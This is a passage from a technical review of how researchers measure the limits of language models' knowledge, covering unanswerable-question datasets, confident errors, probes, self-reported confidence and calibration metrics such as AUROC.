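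The probe may well rely on clues in the text. If a sentence clearly calls for a date or a surname, one correct continuation probably exists. Ahdritz and colleagues balanced the data so that the preceding token couldn't reveal this, but the rest of the sentence still could. The clue is useful here because the test includes only places where the small model is uncertain. If a model is uncertain where there is one correct answer, it probably lacks that answer. For whole questions, it might similarly help to use the wording to judge whether an answer should exist and a separate measure to judge whether the model has it.

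The labels depend on the large model, however. A fact that LLaMA 65B has never learned counts as aleatoric, even though anyone could look it up, and replacing LLaMA 65B with a better model would move the fact to the epistemic class. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* argues more generally that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model of the situation. A coin toss is normally treated as random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. "Unknowable" in this experiment therefore means something like "uncertain for LLaMA 65B too", and it doesn't identify universal unknowns. For example, a large model might be quite sure that "unknown" is the next word after "The number of planets in the universe is", even though nobody knows the number.

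### When universal unknowns become known

Labels for universal unknowns go out of date too, at different speeds. In KUQ's instructions to crowd workers, the example of an unknown future is the best-performing stock of 2030, which anyone will be able to look up in 2031. The label on SelfAware's question about the fastest form of transport in 2050 will last longer. A question about what will happen "in 10 years" has no fixed end date unless the dataset records when it was written. The label on an unsolved problem goes out of date as soon as somebody solves it. Labels on matters of taste may never go out of date.

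The usual scoring handles expired labels badly. If a model solved one of KUQ's 437 unsolved problems and stated the solution plainly, the response would count as an error because it expressed no uncertainty. *UQ* (2025) instead tests whether models can solve unsolved questions. The instructions for its judge rule out any answer that merely states that the problem is open, although such an answer can earn full credit on KUQ.

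Kirichenko and colleagues deal with expiring labels in one dataset, FreshQA, whose answers are kept up to date. They compared versions from October and December 2024 and treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed in between, after the models' training data ended. The label therefore depends on the model's cut-off date and would be wrong for a model trained in 2026. KUQ and SelfAware could similarly record the date on which somebody last confirmed that each question was open.

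A recorded date would also show how a question's category changes when people find the answer. If astronomers counted the planets tomorrow, the number would change from a universal unknown to a model-specific unknown for every existing model. The response "nobody knows", which is correct today, would then be outdated.

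## Errors without warning and questions nobody has asked

Somebody has already thought to ask the unanswerable questions in KUQ and SelfAware. Unknown unknowns are harder to collect, partly because researchers use the term in two ways. It can mean a question that a model answers confidently but incorrectly, or a question that no tester has thought to ask. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses the first meaning.

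Gemma's "BMW" is an unknown unknown in the first sense only, because Gekhman and colleagues had both the question and the gold answer. A question that nobody has asked might be one in the second sense only, because a model might answer it correctly or with obvious doubt. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) uses the term even more loosely, for questions that a model created by combining several fields so that no expert in a single field could answer them.

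### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

To test whether a model's errors come with a warning, researchers grade its answers to a set of questions and compute a signal for each answer without using the gold answer. Common signals are disagreement among repeated samples, the entropy of the sampled answers and the confidence the model states when asked. The researchers then measure how well the signal ranks wrong answers above right ones, usually by AUROC, the same AUC used in the studies of probes. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a stronger warning signal than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

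Suppose a model gets two questions wrong and three right. Of its samples, 60% disagree with the first wrong answer and 0% with the second. For the right answers, the shares are 30%, 10% and 0%. The AUROC is the share of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer in which the wrong one has more disagreement, with ties counting as half. The first error has more disagreement than all three right answers, which adds 3. The second has less than two of them and ties with the third, which adds 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 3.5 ÷ 6, or 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Without the second error, it would be a perfect 1.

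### Familiar words with a local meaning

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied documents that give ordinary words a special meaning. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

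For a more controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions, without the definitions:

| Type of word | Wrong answers | AUROC of disagreement among ten samples | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
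| Invented word | 25% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 15% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All | 29% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The entropy of the samples also scored 0.62. The signals were least useful for redefined common words, which caused the most errors. An invented word looks unfamiliar, but nothing about the word "Trademarks" suggests that its usual meaning is wrong. A model's answer is therefore unlikely to show uncertainty, which makes these questions an unusually hard test of warning signals.

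In a larger set of 761 questions, the model's greedy answer was wrong 229 times. In 93 of these cases, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, so resampling gave no warning. In another 61, all ten samples gave the correct answer. The disagreement signal seems to compare the samples only with one another, so it would treat the model as certain in these 61 cases. Comparing the samples with the greedy answer would have flagged all 61 errors, so the published AUROC probably understates how well the samples can reveal errors.

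Supplying the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the 761 questions from 69.9% to 96.6%. An explanation the model wrote from its own prior knowledge fixed 86 errors but introduced 79, raising accuracy only to 70.8%, so the larger gain depended on information from the document. In real contracts, definitions helped GPT-5.6-terra less, fixing 163 of 320 errors but making 83 correct answers wrong.

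The warnings also improved, though Wu and Xiao tested this with a different model, Jev, which reports its own confidence. When Jev received a short explanation based on the source, the AUROC of its confidence on the invented vocabularies rose from 0.643 to 0.815. But its error rate also fell from 41.8% to 4.6%, so the higher AUROC is based on far fewer errors, which may have been easier to detect.

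### Errors that a model repeats

Stable errors also have sources other than missing definitions. *Too Consistent to Detect* compared how warning signals performed on trivia and science questions when a model always gave the same wrong answer and when its wrong answers varied. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the stable ones.

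The second result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected stable errors for agreement between samples. The results for P(True) and probes are more informative, because the researchers used neither to select the errors. P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on stable errors, and probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86. Both did better on varying errors, which is good evidence that stable errors are harder to detect even with methods that don't compare repeated samples. Stable errors may also make up a growing share of all errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many stable ones.

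A second model can help detect stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. The researchers therefore had another model read each answer and combined a probe on that model's activations with the original probe, which raised the range on stable errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This would probably help less with missing definitions. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with 29% if their errors had been independent. The 78% isn't directly comparable with the 9.6%, because it counts any wrong answer, whether or not the two models gave the same one.

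### Confident errors despite knowledge

Some errors come without warning even though the model can give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues changed prompts, for example by adding a child's request for help with a school project, and studied the errors models made on questions they could otherwise answer. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold for each measure to minimize confident errors and uncertain correct answers, yet 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About a fifth of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned one. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the tuned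 model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99, although it had previously named Scholastic.

However, two of the six examples in the paper are probably not errors. One model answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The gold answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but Parker played the same role in the 2018 remake. Another model answered "species richness" for the number of species in an area, where the gold answer was "biodiversity". "Species richness" is the standard term.

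Any search for confident errors will tend to collect faulty gold answers, because a confident correct answer is marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong. Suppose a model confidently answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 3% of the gold answers are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. About 24 correct answers will then count as confident errors. If the model also makes 40 real confident errors, more than a third of the 64 apparent errors will actually be correct answers. Researchers should check confident errors by hand before drawing conclusions from them.

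### Searching for a classifier's confident mistakes

Researchers used the term "unknown unknowns" for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, before they applied it to language models. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages. Less than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who samples pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed. Reviewers could instead read the pages the classifier is unsure about, but they would then miss its confident mistakes.

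Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The reward was up to 50 cents per page and increased with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. In an early version, participants mostly submitted harmless pages that the system had flagged, because these were easier to find, so the researchers made missed hate speech a separate task. The table compares the final version with an ordinary review, which sampled pages evenly across levels of confidence:

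| Classifier | Errors among pages in the ordinary review | Errors among pages that participants submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The classifier had been 100% confident when it made a quarter of the errors that participants found. These figures show that the search was efficient, but they don't measure how often the classifier fails, because participants chose pages that they expected it to misclassify.

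Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for confident errors. In their example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Their program takes the inputs that the classifier labelled confidently and groups them by similar features and confidence. It then repeatedly selects an input from one of the groups, and a person provides the true label. Each group's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups sampled less, and the program selects from the group with the highest score, so it returns to productive groups but still samples the others.

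The method assumes that confident mistakes cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without informative features, no learning method would do better than blind search.

Their program also gets the same reward for a near-duplicate as for a new kind of mistake. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best strategy under this rule mostly returned photographs of striped cats near a cage. They proposed to score a set of discoveries S by how much of the expected input it covers:

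U(S) = Σₓ c(x) × max sim(x, s), with the maximum taken over every mistake s in S

Here c(x) is the classifier's confidence on input x, and sim measures how similar two inputs are. Another cat near a cage adds almost nothing to the total, while a mistake in a new area can add a lot.

Both methods pick from a fixed collection of inputs, while questions for a language model usually have to be written. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base (2025)* generates questions from passages in a large knowledge base and steers its search towards passages similar to those that led to earlier errors. The researchers can also check the model's answers against the passages.

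### Knowledge Boundary Discovery

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, published in March, trained an agent to find questions on both sides of a model's boundary. The larger model GLM-4-9B writes the questions, and a smaller target model answers them. The agent sees the text of each response and the log-probabilities of its tokens, from which it calculates an entropy E. It then estimates the probability that the question was inside the boundary:

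P(inside | E) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(Eₜₕ − E)))

Eₜₕ is a threshold, and β determines how sharply the probability changes around it. The agent uses these estimates to choose its next question, with an occasional random choice to explore new areas. Its reward is the absolute change in entropy from one response to the next:

rₜ = |Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ|

A jump from a very uncertain response to a very certain one therefore earns far more than a small step near the boundary.

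Wang and Lu count a question as inside the boundary if its entropy is at most 40 and outside if its entropy is at least 170. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 responses fell between these values. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 26.63, while "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" scored 205.71 and "Are there limits to human creativity?" scored 211.29.

These values are too large to be the entropy of a single token choice, although the published formula suggests they are. With Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that entropy would be at most about 15 bits. The values are probably totals over whole responses, in which case long responses will tend to score higher. The question about telemedicine, for example, invites a long response even though a model may know plenty about the subject. The division into two groups may therefore partly reflect whether a question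 calls for a short answer or an open-ended one. Dividing each value by the number of tokens in the response would test this.

The method was validated in three ways, none of which settles whether it finds the limits of knowledge:

- On KUQ, SelfAware and a third human-written dataset, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than seven other measures on average. But the wording of questions in KUQ and SelfAware already gives away much of this difference.
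- Three target models expressed uncertainty about as accurately on the generated questions as on KUQ. Llama 7B-Chat, for example, had an equal error rate of 0.239 on the generated questions and 0.301 on KUQ.
- Over 50 rounds, the agent and human experts both brought the average entropy below 40, while random questions from a popular science book did not. This shows that the agent learned to lower entropy, which is also how the researchers defined success.

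None of these comparisons checks whether the low-entropy answers to the generated questions were correct. Wang and Lu describe questions inside the boundary as ones the model can answer confidently and accurately, but their procedure tests only confidence. If confidence defines what a model knows, a confident error counts as knowledge, and the method cannot detect an unknown unknown in the first sense. For example, if a model consistently answered "BMW" for the Volvo B58, that question would be inside the boundary. Grading the answers against a reliable source would remove the circularity, and the low-entropy wrong answers would then be the most interesting findings.

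### Why the list is never complete

A tester can't list the questions that they haven't thought of, because writing one down takes it off the list. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns (2025)* describes this process formally for an agent exploring an environment. If 𝒮ₜ is the set of states the agent is aware of after t rounds of exploration, and Vₜ₊₁ is the set it visits in the next round, then

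𝒮ₜ₊₁ = 𝒮ₜ ∪ Vₜ₊₁

Every unknown state that the agent reaches becomes known to it. Similarly, when a tester discovers that Gemma answers "BMW", the failure stops being an unknown unknown for the tester. It remains one for Gemma, whose weights haven't changed, so Gemma will make the same error tomorrow with the same confidence.

A tester can list the errors a model makes without warning on a fixed set of questions, but not on all possible questions. Any conclusion about the rest depends on an assumption about how they relate to the questions already asked. The most useful assumption is that both come from the same defined population, such as the questions sent to a particular service in one month. If a tester draws 400 of these at random and finds 12 errors without warning, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%.

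Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, provide the data for such an estimate. They asked five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, 142 factual questions and recorded whether the responses contained a hedge such as "I think". They also asked each question with its main subject removed, so that a question about the tribe of Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The last two rows follow from their published rates:

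| Result | Complete questions | Questions without their subject |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the models attempted | 98% | 66% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | 39% | 52% |
| Unhedged wrong answers, among all questions | 30% | 25% |
| Unhedged wrong answers, among attempts | 30% | 38% |

Removing the subject from a question lowered the rate of errors without warning per question but raised it per attempted answer, because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering. A report should therefore state which rate it uses and what counts as a warning. Hedges were a weak warning here, with an AUROC of 0.56. The rates also depend on the mix of questions, and about a quarter of the questions here were misconception questions from TruthfulQA.

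A random sample can also roughly indicate how much a tester has yet to discover. Suppose eight kinds of unflagged error each appear only once in a sample of 1,000 questions. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next question reveals a new kind is about 8 in 1,000. The result depends on how the tester sorts errors into kinds, and it applies only to the population sampled. A sample of Wikidata questions, for instance, can't show how often a model will misread a contract that redefines "Trademarks".

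## Why behaviour, self-report and internal measures disagree

Most of the measures so far come from separate studies with different models, questions and graders, so their results could differ for many reasons. But studies that apply several measures to the same model and questions also find large disagreements. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting what a model doesn't know, including token probabilities, stated confidence, a probe and an extra "none of the above" option. On 1,000 questions about everyday situations, some pairs of methods gave the same result for Mistral-7B only 7% of the time.

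### Checking answers against the training data

When a model fails a question, researchers usually can't tell whether its training data contained the answer. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could check, because they tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They sort answers into four types:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the training data | Type I, robust memorization | Type II, knowledge attrition |
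| Fact not in the training data | Type III, systematic generalization | Type IV, epistemic void |

Internal signals divide the types further. A Type II error counts as "latent knowledge" if these signals favour the correct answer, and as "weight-level erasure" if they don't. "Erasure" is too strong a term, because the model may never have learned the fact. "Systematic generalization" is also too strong here, because all the factual questions had four options, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

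The "seen" questions come from passages in the training data, and the "unseen" ones concern events after 25 March 2025. The main unseen set leaves out every question that any of the three models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without options. An appendix gives results without this filter.

Each model answered every question 11 times, once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 1. In the table below, consistency is the share of answers that went to the most frequent option. Self-verification is how often the model was right when it judged a proposed answer "correct" or "incorrect". The "best fixed verdict" column gives the self-verification score for always choosing whichever verdict is right more often, calculated from the accuracy. The probe score is the average probability that a linear probe assigned to the correct answer. All figures are percentages.

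| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Consistency | Self-verification | Best fixed verdict | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Academic, seen | 75.5 | 86.8 | 28.0 | 75.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B | Current events, filtered | 32.9 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| 7B | Current events, unfiltered | 47.5 | 77.3 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 80.8 |
| 13B | Academic, seen | 79.8 | 91.1 | 62.5 | 79.8 | 76.2 |
| 13B | Current events, filtered | 36.4 | 71.1 | 48.4 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
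| 13B | Current events, unfiltered | 52.6 | 78.0 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 82.7 |
| 32B | Academic, seen | 83.0 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| 32B | Current events, filtered | 43.8 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 51.1 |
| 32B | Current events, unfiltered | 60.5 | 85.4 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 83.0 |

The filter makes current events look much harder. For the 32B model, the accuracy gap between academic questions and current events was 39 points with the filter and 22 without it. Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unseen material stays below 50% even at this size, but it was 60.5% on the unfiltered current events. Without the filter, the probe score was higher for current events than for academic questions in all three models. On RealTime QA, a second set of news questions, the 32B model's accuracy gap stayed at about 40 points with or without the filter, so the filter's effect depends heavily on the questions.

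The self-verification scores are even harder to interpret. The 7B model scored lowest on the academic questions, which it answered best. It judged only 28.0% of the answers correctly, although 75.5% of them were right. If both figures cover the same answers, it must have rejected more than 60% of its right answers. That is underconfidence, though Ye and colleagues call the result overconfidence. The prompt always used A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", so the model may have preferred the letter B. Swapping the letters would test this.

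The 32B model scored much higher, at 83.8%, but accepting every answer would have scored 83.0%. On the unfiltered current events, it beat the best fixed verdict (the same judgement for every answer) by 3.8 points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that self-assessment collapses outside the training data, but they don't refute it either, because there is little room to beat a fixed verdict when most answers are right. A measure such as d′ would allow a fair comparison. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

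Their main evidence that models store facts they can't express comes from subjects that appear exactly once in the training data. On these, the 7B model had a probe score of 84% and an accuracy of 54%. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because a probe that gave a probability of 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84%. A second probe in the study picks one of the four options, so its accuracy can be set beside the model's:

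| Model | Subjects seen once: model | Subjects seen once: probe | Current events, unfiltered: model | Current events, unfiltered: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% |
| 13B | 60.9% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| 32B | 68.2% | 79.4% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

The probe beats the model by 11 to 22 points on the rare subjects, but this is weak evidence that the model stores facts it can't recall, because the probe also wins by 14 to 22 points on events that happened after training. Older knowledge may help with some of those events, but even on the filtered ones, the 7B model's probe was right 52.9% of the time and the model 32.9%. The probe may instead have learned which options sound plausible.

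### Three kinds of conflict between probes and answers

An older study compared probes and answers question by question. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that were already dated at the time. (They are a different team from the makers of UnknownBench.) They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe is uncertain.
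- Deception: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They keep this name from earlier work and don't mean that the model intends anything.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers on others.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "true" for a false statement. The disagreement counts as confabulation if the probe assigns 0.55 to "false", and as deception if it assigns 0.95. The probe is scored as correct in both cases, but at 0.55 it barely favours the right answer and has mostly just avoided the model's overconfidence. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for an error that no tested wording corrects.

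These are the accuracies for GPT-J on three sets of questions with two possible answers each:

| Method | BoolQ (general questions) | SciQ (science) | CREAK (true or false claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The gain from averaging the probe's predictions with the model's answers on SciQ is good evidence of heterogeneity, because the answers would add nothing to a probe that already captured all their information. Deception was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, so the model may have favoured "true" or "false" regardless of the claim, like the small Qwen model that answered "YES" to every logic question. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and think that better prompts probably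 exist for CREAK.

Some of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled examples, which the model didn't get. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Comparing a trained probe with a model that hasn't been fine-tuned therefore can't show how much information the model's answers leave out.

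### SliCK against P(True)

In a 2024 study of fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues compared how well P(True) and SliCK predict which questions a model will still get wrong after fine-tuning on other questions. They gave PaLM 2-S the gold answer to each test question and labelled the question unknown if P(True) fell below a threshold. By moving the threshold, they could label any share of the questions unknown, including 33%, the share that SliCK labels Unknown from repeated sampling. They then fine-tuned the model on other questions and checked how many of the "unknown" ones it answered correctly.

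SliCK's Unknown labels matched the fine-tuned models' answers much better than P(True)'s did. The models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the questions SliCK labelled Unknown, but a much larger share of those P(True) labelled unknown when both methods labelled the same number. Gekhman and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

The test suits SliCK because both require the model to produce the answer, in the same format and with the same exact-match grader. P(True) measures whether the model accepts a supplied answer. A model might reject "Punta Gorda" when asked to judge it and still produce it when asked for the capital. The result is good evidence that sampling is better than P(True) at predicting whether the model will later produce the right answer, but it doesn't show which method is better at finding stored facts.

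### Disagreements that settings can explain

Many disagreements disappear when researchers use the same rules, prompts and questions for every measure. For example, studies differ in how they combine repeated attempts at a question. SliCK calls a fact known after one correct answer, while *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) calls it known only if all the sampled answers are correct, and unknown only if all are wrong. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time, ten samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, but all ten will be correct only 11% of the time. The second rule will therefore usually leave the fact unlabelled, even though SliCK calls it known. Training a probe only on labelled questions also makes its task easier, because the uncertain cases have been removed.

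Averaging has a similar effect. *LUMOS* measures the model's accuracy as the share of its 11 answers to each question that are right, but gives the option-picking probe one choice per question. A model that picks the right option in 60% of its answers to every question scores 60%, even though its most frequent answer would be right nearly every time. This difference alone could explain part of the gap between model and probe.

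The gap between measures also depends on how the model is prompted. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the 7B model's accuracy on the subjects seen once from 53.6% to 63.3%. The probe's score doesn't depend on the prompt, so its lead shrank from 22 points to 12. If a method judges whether the model's current answer is right, its verdict may rightly change when the answer does. Zhao and colleagues count it against the methods that their verdicts often changed when the answer options were shuffled, but Mistral-7B itself changed its answer on 27% to 47% of the questions that a method accepted both times.

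Thresholds probably explain much of the 7% agreement between methods. If one method labels 98% of the questions unknown and another labels 5% unknown, they can agree on at most 7% of the questions, even if they rank them in the same order. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual procedure for setting a threshold sometimes produced 0.98, which rejects nearly every question, and sometimes 0.01, which accepts nearly every one. When they replaced these extreme thresholds with 0.5 for stated confidence, the overlap between verdicts before and after shuffling the options rose from 0.05 to 0.48, where 1 means identical verdicts. Other causes may explain the considerable disagreement that remained.

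Finally, the same measure can perform better on some questions than on others. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B answered 52% of questions about the most popular subjects correctly, made errors that came from a strong association with the subject on 14%, and made other errors on 34%. For the least popular subjects, the shares were 5%, 1% and 94%. If a detector has an AUC of 0.6 on the association errors and 0.9 on the others, roughly what they measured, its overall AUC is 0.81 for popular subjects and 0.90 for unpopular ones. These are averages weighted by the number of errors of each kind. Two studies could therefore disagree about the same detector because one asked about more popular subjects.

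### Disagreements that remain

Producing an answer and verifying one are different tasks, so their results can disagree even with the same questions, grader and prompt style. When a model produces an answer, all possible answers share a total probability of 1, while P(True), the probability the model assigns to a given answer being true, is calculated separately for each answer. For example, a right and a wrong answer can both have a P(True) of 0.95, but their probabilities of being produced can't both exceed 0.5. In that case, P(True) doesn't indicate which of the two the model would produce.

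Training also shapes self-reports. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several instruction-tuned models on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average probability they assigned to their answers. A constant exaggeration would be easy to correct. For example, if a model's stated confidence is 80%, 90% and 100% on three answers when it should be 20%, 30% and 40%, subtracting 60 points fixes it. But if the model gives 95% every time, no adjustment to that number can recover which answers deserve more confidence.

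Instruction-tuned models seem closer to the second case. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had a weak positive correlation with output probabilities in base models and practically none in instruction-tuned ones (−0.005 across tasks, models and prompts). The base models weren't reliable either, but their stated confidence varied enough for the correlation to show.

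Information missing from a model's self-report may still be in its activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B to predict how often the model was right and how confident it would say it was. The probes explained 55% and 85% of the variance on test questions, respectively, but their directions in the activations were at right angles. This would explain how a probe can predict errors that the model's self-report doesn't reflect.

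A probe can also disagree with the model because it has learned something other than what the model knows. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree with one another. In most of their tests on factual recall, a classifier that counted the words in the prompt did as well as the probe. Almost any model may have to guess where an obscure village is, for example, so a probe might predict disagreement from the question's wording alone. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) therefore compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer, a control that more studies should adopt.

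Even after controlling for words, a probe trained on correctness may pick up the model's own judgement of its answer. To separate correctness from that judgement, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that a model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. The study covered mathematics and questions about film actors, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives a probability of 0.86 to "Yes" when asked whether it believes the answer is correct.

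A simple probe can be made by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. Lu built one from each of two subjects and tested it on the other. A probe that detects correctness should rank right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. Lu's probes ranked the wrong ones higher 57% to 87% of the time, although they weren't trained on the model's judgements. This is strong evidence that probes and self-reports aren't independent, so agreement between them adds less support than it seems to. But Lu selected conflicts in which the model was confident, which are hard cases for anything computed from its activations. The result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, and more complex probes might do better.

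### One fact under five measures

The scores that *Inside-Out* published for the Volvo B58 bus show both kinds of disagreement. All five verdicts below concern Gemma 2 9B and the answer "Volvo Buses":

| Measure | Result | Does Gemma know the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | "BMW" | no |
| At least one correct answer in 1,000 samples | "Volvo" expected about 12 times, "Volvo Buses" never sampled | yes with the judge, no with exact match |
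| P(True), threshold 0.5 | 0.980 | yes |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 0.465 | no |
| Probe, ranking of six candidates | first | yes |

Two of these conflicts depend on the success rule and the threshold. The disagreement within the second row disappears if we accept "Volvo", and the probe's two results differ only because its top score is just below the threshold. We can avoid both settings by using each score to choose between "BMW" and "Volvo Buses". P(True) is higher for "Volvo Buses" (0.980 against 0.941), and so is the probe's score (0.465 against 0.024). The model is still far more likely to produce "BMW", with a probability of 0.761 against almost zero.

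That conflict is between production and verification, and no choice of threshold will remove it. The agreement between P(True) and the probe is also fragile, since P(True) can't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The production result is the right measure of whether Gemma will give the correct answer. There is some evidence that Gemma has information about the answer, but a researcher would need to rule out that the probe only detected the word "Volvo" in the question.

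### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Repeated sampling with several prompts is the best-supported method for choosing fine-tuning data, because SliCK's labels are good predictors of what the model can produce after training. Researchers can then remove the examples labelled unknown or replace their answers with "I don't know". The labels should come from the exact model they plan to train.

A system that decides when to retrieve documents needs a cheap estimate before the model answers. Let *p* be the chance of a right answer from memory, *r* the chance with documents, V the value of a right answer and C the cost of a search. Searching is worthwhile if

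V × (r − p) > C

If a right answer is worth ten searches and documents give a 90% chance of one, the system should search whenever *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly without documents, is below 80%. A classifier trained on the model's past successes could estimate *p*. It can rely on surface cues as long as the questions in use resemble its training questions. A word counter that predicts failures as well as a probe is preferable here because it needs less compute. The estimate must be made before documents are added to the prompt, since irrelevant documents can make a model refuse questions it could have answered.

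An audit of what a model stores should test for it in many ways, because the main danger is missing something. To check whether a model has memorised private information, for example, an auditor should try many wordings, many samples, recognition tests and the original context, as WikiProfile does, and follow up on any success. Each method needs a control for leaks and guesses, such as the same test on invented people or on events after training. Open training data helps the auditor choose the facts and the controls, but it shows only what a model could have learned. A probe can suggest where to look, but shouldn't count as proof on its own.

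To warn users about errors, a measure has to score the answer they receive, under the settings they use. Calibration alone is a poor guide to which measure does this best. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement among samples had a worse calibration error but was about twice as good at separating answers by how likely they were to be right. Stated confidence also barely correlated between slightly different prompts.

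This favours agreement among samples over stated confidence, though not in every setting. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which signal is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers stay the same. Developers should therefore test the candidates on their own users' questions and report AUROC as well as calibration. They should also check errors on popular subjects separately, because these more often come from strong associations, and the usual signals miss such errors. Training a model to refuse doesn't reliably solve that problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions the models had got wrong, the refusal rate reached 82% for errors without a strong association but only 33% for errors with one. For errors with a strong association, an outside source or a second model is a better check than another measure of the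 same model's confidence.
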